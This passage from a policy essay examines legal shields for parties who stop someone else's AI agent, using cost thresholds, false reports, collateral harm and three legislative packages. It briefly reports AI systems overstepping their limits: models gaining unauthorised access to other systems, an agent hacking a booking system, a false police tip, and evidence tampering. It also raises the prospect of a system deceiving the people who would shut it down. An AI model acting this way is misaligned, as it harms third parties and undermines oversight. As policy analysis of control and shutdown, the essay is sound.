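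Full immunity makes the victim and the host act too often. At a 3 per cent chance of danger, a stop prevents $1.5 million of expected harm but causes about $2.9 million. The victim and the host would still go ahead, because other people bear most of the cost. The problem is worst for victims, who would stop a stranger's system even if the chance of danger were only one in a thousand. The outsider has so little at stake that it remains slightly too cautious even with immunity.

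Real outsiders have other motives, including kindness and the wish to be known as the person who stopped a rogue AI. There may also be many of them. If 20 researchers independently examine a harmless agent and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to stop it, the chance that at least one does so is 64 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The risk grows as more people have the means to act, even if each is careful.

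### Stopping the wrong system

In the decision rule, p is the chance that this system is the dangerous one. An intervener may be certain that an attack is happening without knowing its source. Hugging Face, for example, traced the July attack only as far as Modal's customer.

Suppose the attack is coming from one of ten equally likely servers, each with a different owner. The chance for each server is 10 per cent, which is above the 6 per cent threshold, so under the rule the intervener should stop all ten, harming nine innocent owners. With 20 servers, the chance for each falls to 5 per cent and the intervener should stop none. A court would probably find both results hard to accept, and the intervener would do better to narrow the list.

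Asking the suspected operator may not settle the question either, because the operator may not know what its own system did. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which it found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January. If a victim of the January intrusion had asked Anthropic about it at the start of August, the company might have honestly but wrongly denied it.

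Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no further incidents as serious. The wider search is a much more reliable basis for a denial, but no operator could repeat it while a victim waited on the phone.

### Sabotage and forged emergencies

Some wrongful stops are deliberate. A company might falsely tell a host that a competitor's agent is attacking it. It could also put a competitor's legitimate product on a blocklist, as Enigma accuses Malwarebytes of doing. Or it could plant text that causes the competitor's agent to do something alarming, then report what the agent did. This would be harder to punish because the report would be true.

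Copyright complaints give some idea of how often people misuse a fast removal process. Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter found in 2006 that 57 per cent of the notices asking Google to remove search links came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. Competitors do sometimes copy each other, so many of those notices may have been justified. A larger study that Urban published with Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield in 2016 looked at automated notices, mostly to Google. In about 4 per cent, the material did not match the work the sender claimed to own. Another 28 per cent were of doubtful validity for other reasons.

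These rates count mistaken and questionable notices, and most of the senders were probably careless rather than malicious. YouTube's early copyright transparency reports estimated likely abuse at more than 6 per cent of the videos reported through its public form, but well under 1 per cent of those reported through tools reserved for vetted rights holders. A host's abuse desk might see a similar difference between reports from strangers and reports from hospitals or security firms it already knows. False reports about AI agents could be more common than false copyright notices, since shutting down a rival's whole service is worth more than removing one video.

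An impostor can also invent an emergency. American technology companies may give police some customer data without a court order if someone's life is in danger. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that the previous year Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses and phone numbers to hackers who sent forged emergency requests. Letting staff act before a judge had reviewed the request made the procedure both useful and vulnerable. A fast channel for stopping AI agents would have the same weakness.

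The agent may be easier to deceive than the host's staff. One agent shut down for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. Perez therefore argues that a separate mechanism should check who is giving a stop command and whether they are authorised to give it. The agent should not be able to make that judgement or disable the mechanism.

Attackers can also target stopping mechanisms. In 2017 investigators at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia found malicious software, later named Triton, written to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. It was discovered only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. If a host installed an automatic tool for stopping agents, an attacker who took control of the tool could stop every customer's agents at once.

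### Pranks and passenger alarms

Railways have had emergency controls that anyone can use for more than a century. Greater Anglia, an English train operator, counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Nobody seems to have published a matching count of genuine uses, so the figure does not show what share of alarms were false.

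Railways and transit systems have tried to deter such misuse partly by punishing it. By 1933, the alarm handles on British trains carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use. Fines work less well when nobody can tell who pulled the handle, and an anonymous report to a host creates the same difficulty.

Another way to limit abuse is to keep quiet about the stop control. Washington's transit authority chose not to publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

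British trains now also limit what the alarm does. If a passenger pulls it between stations, the driver gets a message and decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. This prevents most needless stops in tunnels, but passengers may not realise that anyone has received the message. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. According to Perez, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little response and could not open the doors. About 13 of them, including some children, climbed out onto the track.

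A host that sends every report to a human reviewer would face a similar problem. The review would prevent many wrongful stops, but a hospital that heard nothing back might think the host was ignoring it and try something more dangerous, such as entering the server on its own.

### False reports from AI systems

An AI system can send a false report without anyone intending it to. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form as though it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

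CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action the company had found, and says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

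That seems fair for one tip that a spam filter caught, but a host's abuse desk could have more trouble with a large number of them. Suppose one report in 20 is genuine, and the host checks each one by looking for a burst of outgoing connections, which appears in 90 per cent of genuine cases and 10 per cent of false ones. A report that passes this check has a 32 per cent chance of being genuine, above the 6 per cent threshold. If automated reports multiply until only one in 200 is genuine, that chance falls to 4 per cent. The host should then no longer act on such a report without further evidence, even if it comes from a hospital that is under attack.

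### Stops that cause harm themselves

A stop can destroy evidence of what the system was doing. The intervener may later need that evidence to prove the danger was real, and an innocent operator may need it to prove there was none. Logs are safest where the system cannot reach them, since some models have tampered with evidence in experiments.

Shutting down a machine can also be more dangerous than leaving it running. On the evening of 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars stopped for the night at Nantes, Quebec, on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept under pressure.

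After he left, the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. With no locomotive running, the air slowly leaked out of the brakes. Shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll, and about 15 minutes later it derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic and exploded. The accident killed 47 people and destroyed 40 buildings.

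It would be unfair to blame the firefighters. OHS Online's *Final Report Lists Many Contributing Factors in Lac-Megantic Derailment* (2014) reports that investigators identified 18 contributing factors. The train would probably have stayed put if the engineer had set enough hand brakes. The firefighters dealt with a real emergency, but the danger came from something else the engine was doing, which they had no obvious way of seeing.

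An intervener who stops an AI agent could easily cause harm by interrupting other work the agent is doing. An agent that is attacking a hospital might also be managing the cooling in a chemical warehouse. Chemical plants have written procedures for shutting equipment down in a safe order, because stopping everything at once can cause an explosion or a toxic leak. The operator of an AI agent may know the equivalent order for its own system, but a host or a researcher usually will not.

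In the decision rule, K includes this kind of harm. If shutting the agent down would cause $60 million of collateral harm and prevent only $50 million, the threshold rises above 100 per cent, and even an intervener who is certain of the danger should not shut it down. The intervener may still be able to block the agent's connections to the hospital and leave the cooling system running.

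## What conditions a shield could carry

A legislature that wanted to protect interveners would have to decide whom to protect, for which acts and on what terms. Recent plans for AI emergencies help with some of these choices, although most of the plans cover what governments and AI developers should do.

### Plans for AI emergencies

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), examines situations in which people can no longer adequately constrain a general-purpose AI system. It finds no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It advises developers to rehearse escalation procedures and prepare fast containment measures. It also recommends that governments protect developers' employees who report dangers, which would help an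 engineer who raises the alarm but not a hosting company that shuts the system down.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. In an accident where many agents interact too fast for people to supervise, the remedy is a circuit-breaker, an automatic stop that is set up in advance and quick to reset, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. If a system is trying to escape human control, officials would authorise increasingly drastic measures, up to cutting the power. A host could install a circuit-breaker now, but the drastic measures would need government authority.

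Other plans also rely mainly on officials. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) was written for policymakers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council recommended how the government should respond to a robot insurgency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

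In the proposal that bears most directly on hosts, Perez would let the agency overseeing an AI system order infrastructure companies to interrupt specified agent activity when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. The order could go to a cloud provider, a model-hosting service or a gateway that carries an agent's requests to its tools. It would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users, and state the conditions for restarting and who could certify that the operator had met them. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Anyone affected could get a prompt review.

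A binding requirement for infrastructure companies to help stop an AI agent would be new. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop anything, none of them addressed to such companies. The orders he proposes would also depend on a plan, made before the agent was deployed, that bound every company whose help was needed to stop it.

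None of Perez's proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act and RAND's recommendations protects a private party who stops someone else's AI system without an order. Perez comes closest, because he would require any physical machine that an agent controls to have a marked manual control that anyone present could use to stop it safely. A bystander could then act, but the proposal leaves open who pays if the machine was harmless.

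### Who qualifies

The simplest shield would protect only hosts, which are easy to identify and own the equipment they switch off. It would not help a hospital under attack if the attacker's host never responded.

A legislature could also extend the shield to specialists whom the government has vetted. The hack-back programme of August 2026 admits only vetted companies working under federal oversight, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). Vetting should keep out some reckless firms, but a researcher who discovers how to stop an agent will rarely have applied for vetting beforehand.

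The widest shield would cover anyone who acted reasonably. The proposals closest to a shield for emergency action cover research. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, called on policymakers to make a safe harbour for good-faith research a top priority. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, wants safe harbours for research by universities and small companies. Extending these to people who stop AI systems would require stricter conditions, because stopping a system by mistake can take a business offline, whereas a mistaken test usually just takes up some of the developer's staff time.

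### Which acts the shield covers

Emergency actions range from refusing service or blocking traffic, to pausing or deleting a program on the intervener's own equipment, to sending a stop command to someone else's agent or accessing the machine it runs on. A shield limited to reversible acts on the intervener's own infrastructure is the easiest to justify, but it would not cover stopping an agent that has moved to someone else's machine.

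The U.S. House of Representatives draft of the AI Kill Switch Act would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider requiring companies to be able to take milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. A shield could require the host to choose the mildest measure that would work. But a host may not know which one that is in an emergency, so it would be safer to protect any reversible measure that was reasonable at the time.

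If hosts could identify agents better, they could stop them more precisely. Perez cites a proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues for separate agent channels, which a provider could shut down while leaving human users connected. He also cites Gillian Hadfield, who has discussed suspending an agent's registration. Both ideas would work best against agents whose operators follow the rules, because an agent using a login stolen from a person would look like that person.

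The tools for precise stops were also immature when *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) assessed them for governments. The paper found no technological obstacle to restricting a whole data centre, but gave its lowest readiness rating to software that monitors or restricts particular AI tasks. A host can usually suspend one account, but picking out one agent among the programs in that account may be much harder.

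The shield would also have to specify whether it covers shutdowns that happen without a human decision. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set out to build "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A rule about what the intervener believed makes little sense for such procedures. A court could instead ask whether the company had tested them properly and kept a way to reverse mistaken shutdowns.

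### What evidence of danger is needed

A shield could require an honest belief, a reasonable belief or an official finding that the AI system is dangerous. An honest-belief standard protects people who panic. An official finding prevents more mistakes but usually takes longer.

A shield could borrow its definition of danger from some existing laws. Under South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which predates its AI Basic Act, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. In Vietnam, officials can have certain older AI systems suspended if they determine that the systems risk causing serious harm. Perez found no other risk-based trigger that was independent of the regulated company's own judgement. The Korean wording would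 not cover an agent that was emptying pensioners' bank accounts, so a shield would probably need to include serious financial harm too.

Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system might deceive the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, so the evidence should come from a source the agent cannot alter. A host could compare the hospital's logs with its own network records, which the agent is less likely to control. The law could also accept weaker evidence for a pause than for a deletion.

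Maldonado would also require the government to show, before restricting an American model, that the dangerous capability is not already available in foreign or freely downloadable models. That test is sensible when officials want to withdraw a model from the public. It would be a poor one for stopping an agent in the middle of an attack, because an attack on a hospital does the same harm whether or not another model could have carried it out.

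### Notice and records

Maldonado wants companies to get written notice and a chance to respond before the government switches off their models. She points out that officials presented their evidence against Anthropic's models verbally in June 2026, and that public accounts of that evidence conflict. An intervener facing an attack often cannot wait for a response, but it can send the operator a written explanation as it acts.

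The intervener should notify an authority at the same time as the system's provider. The EU's AI Act requires a company using a high-risk system to report a serious incident first to the provider and then to the authorities. Perez would have both receive the report together. California already requires large AI developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will do so from January 2027. Interveners could have the same deadline. But Perez notes that neither state's law specifies what the recipient must do with the report. Notice would achieve little unless the law named an office with staff able to assess it.

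The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve evidence covers the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and its telemetry (the records of how it has been running). Since July 2026, Chinese rules on AI services that imitate human interaction have also required providers to store the records if they stop a service over a major security threat.

A host could not always meet the American condition, because it has no weights to keep if the model runs on another company's servers. A shield should require interveners to preserve what they control and not to destroy anything else without good reason. This could still burden a host, because a copy of a server may contain patient records that the host would then have to protect.

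### Time limits and restarting

A short time limit protects a customer whose system was harmless. Gruetzemacher's argument counts against one, because lifting containment before anyone has removed the threat leaves everyone as exposed as before, and a hostile system may have left dormant copies on other devices.

One way to reconcile the two is to put the time limit on the legal protection. A host might be protected for the first 72 hours of a pause, and longer only if an agency or court agreed. Once the protection ended, the host could still keep the account suspended, but it would have to rely on its contract. This would give the host a reason to present its evidence quickly, without forcing it to restart an agent it still believed was dangerous.

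A restart can also be partial. Maldonado recounts that after the June order, Anthropic's Mythos 5 returned first to roughly 100 vetted American institutions. A host could similarly restore a customer's online shop while keeping the agent's outgoing connections blocked.

Someone also has to decide when it is safe to restart the system. The operator wants its system back, and an intervener that competes with the operator may want it to stay off, so neither should have the final say. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to stop in a "safe state", but Perez notes that the Act does not define that state or specify who may authorise a restart.

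### Review, fault and compensation

A wrongly suspended customer should get a decision within a day or two on whether the system can restart, and a separate review can settle months later who owes what. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for quick reconsideration of official orders, but a private suspension would need its own reviewer, with staff on duty at weekends.

Perez's proposal and the AI Kill Switch Act set no standard of fault for interveners. Good Samaritan laws don't protect gross negligence, and the same limit would suit a host that pauses an account. A shield could require ordinary care for deletion or for entering another person's machine, because mistakes there are harder to undo. This stricter standard would discourage some useful interventions, but deletion and entry are also the acts most likely to hurt a stranger.

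The two proposals also leave open who compensates a customer whose harmless system goes offline. Existing arguments about AI liability concern the harm that agents do. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should pay for all harm their agents cause or only for harm they failed to take reasonable care to prevent. In its example, an Australian asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

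Suppose a host had stopped that agent and taken an unrelated shop offline with it. The shop could plausibly blame the user, the company that built the agent, the model's developer or the host. Working out each one's share of the blame might take years. A public or industry fund could pay the shop promptly and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The fund would lose money whenever that party was bankrupt or impossible to find, so it would need financing, perhaps from a small levy on hosts and AI developers.

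Perez would reduce these losses in advance by requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to stay able to provide a minimum service without AI. A hospital that can still triage patients on paper suffers much less from a mistaken stop. Keeping staff trained to do this would cost money every year, even if no stop ever happened.

### Penalties for bad faith

A June 2026 draft amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) offers a model for dealing with competitors. It would withhold an antitrust exemption if the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission determined that the companies were not acting in good faith or were being unreasonably anticompetitive.

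*Enigma* may allow a suspended customer to defeat a host's immunity merely by alleging a bad motive. A liability shield could prevent this by requiring an agency to find that the motive was bad. But a small company with a genuine complaint would then depend on a busy agency to investigate it. The law could also let a court make the finding, provided the customer first produced specific evidence.

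Losing the shield is also a weak penalty for someone who never needed it, such as a company that sends a host a false report and leaves the host to act on it. A shield should therefore make anyone who knowingly lies about an emergency liable for the resulting losses, as copyright law does with false complaints. Punishing honest mistakes too might make hospitals hesitate to report real attacks.

### Three packages

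These choices can be combined in many ways, and the three packages below are examples. Only the first closely follows a published proposal, by Perez.

| | Faster public orders | Narrow shield | Broad shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Companies that receive an order | Hosts, and victims on their own networks | Also victims acting elsewhere, researchers and volunteers |
| Acts covered | Those in the order | Reversible acts on the intervener's own infrastructure | Also stop commands and entry into other people's machines |
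| Evidence | An agency's finding of serious, imminent harm | A reasonable belief, backed by records | The same, and nobody with authority could act in time |
| Time limit | Set by law, with renewal on new evidence | 72 hours of protection unless an agency or court extends it | The same |
| Fault | Existing law | Protected unless grossly negligent | Ordinary care required outside the intervener's own infrastructure |
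| Innocent losers | Existing law | A fund pays | A fund pays, then recovers from careless interveners |

Both shields would require notice, preserved records and quick review, and would penalise bad faith. The broad shield would also require amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Public orders can be fast. Perez cites a report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 in June. But the reasons for that order were disputed, and it affected far more people than necessary, so a better procedure might take longer. To allow some extra time, Perez would delay certain irreversible actions, for example by holding an agent's bank transfers before settlement.

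It is also uncertain whether governments want such powers. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. There is also little evidence about which laws would work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveyed 24 American experts because it was still unclear how well the available measures worked.

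Companies can arrange part of the narrow shield themselves. According to TechTarget, some already include terms resembling a kill switch in their contracts with AI vendors. Such terms can settle in advance who may stop a system and who pays, but they bind only the companies that sign them.

### Four cases

| Case | Faster public orders | Narrow shield | Broad shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host suspends a suspected agent | Waits for an order or relies on its contract | Protected | Protected |
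| A victim disables the attacking server | Not protected, but can ask for an order to the host | Not protected | Protected if nobody else could act in time |
| A researcher has a working stop command | Gives it to the agency | Gives it to the host | May send it if nobody else could act in time |
| A competitor acts on a pretext | Has to deceive an official | Can abuse a host's powers or deceive a host | Can also enter the rival's machines |

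The host gains most from the narrow shield. Suppose it pauses an account after a hospital reports an attack, then learns the next morning that the attack came from elsewhere. Under the first package, the suspended customer could sue, and the host would rely on its suspension clause. Under either shield, the fund would pay the customer, and the host would be immune if it had checked its records and sent the notices. The broad shield would give the host no additional protection in this case.

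The condition that nobody else could act in time is crucial for the victim. Hugging Face would not have met it in July, because Modal, the host, could shut the agents out of the customer's application they were attacking from. The condition would have protected that customer from a counterattack. If Modal had been unreachable, the broad shield would have allowed Hugging Face to pause the application, and the fund would have compensated the customer. Neither of the other packages gives a victim in that position a lawful way to stop the server itself, although the first might lead to an order to the company that supplies the host's network connection.

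The researcher is the hardest case. A command that works on every copy of an agent could stop it across twenty clouds at once, which no single host can do. The first package would depend on an official taking seriously a researcher they don't know. Perez observes that AI laws mostly rely on what regulated companies know and give bystanders little standing. He proposes that credible evidence from a company using a high-risk system should require a reasoned decision within a fixed period. A legislature could give researchers the same right to a decision without letting them send the command themselves.

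The broad shield would let the researcher act faster, but the researcher may not know what else the command will stop. The shield could require testing the command first on an isolated copy of the system, if the researcher has one. This case may become less common if operators adopt Perez's proposed separate check on stop commands. Fewer strangers would then have a working command, and those who did might have stolen someone's credentials to get it.

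The competitor would find the first package hardest to abuse, because an official would examine the evidence before anything stopped. But if the competitor deceived the official, the stop would have the force of law, and the target might struggle to sue anyone except the competitor.

Under the narrow shield, a cloud company that sells its own AI agents could pause a rival's agent and say it looked dangerous. Even if the rival got a quick review and its files were intact, a two-day outage during a product launch might lose it important customers. The broad shield would let a competitor enter the rival's server, supposedly to stop an attack, and read its code and customer records, which restarting the agent would not undo.
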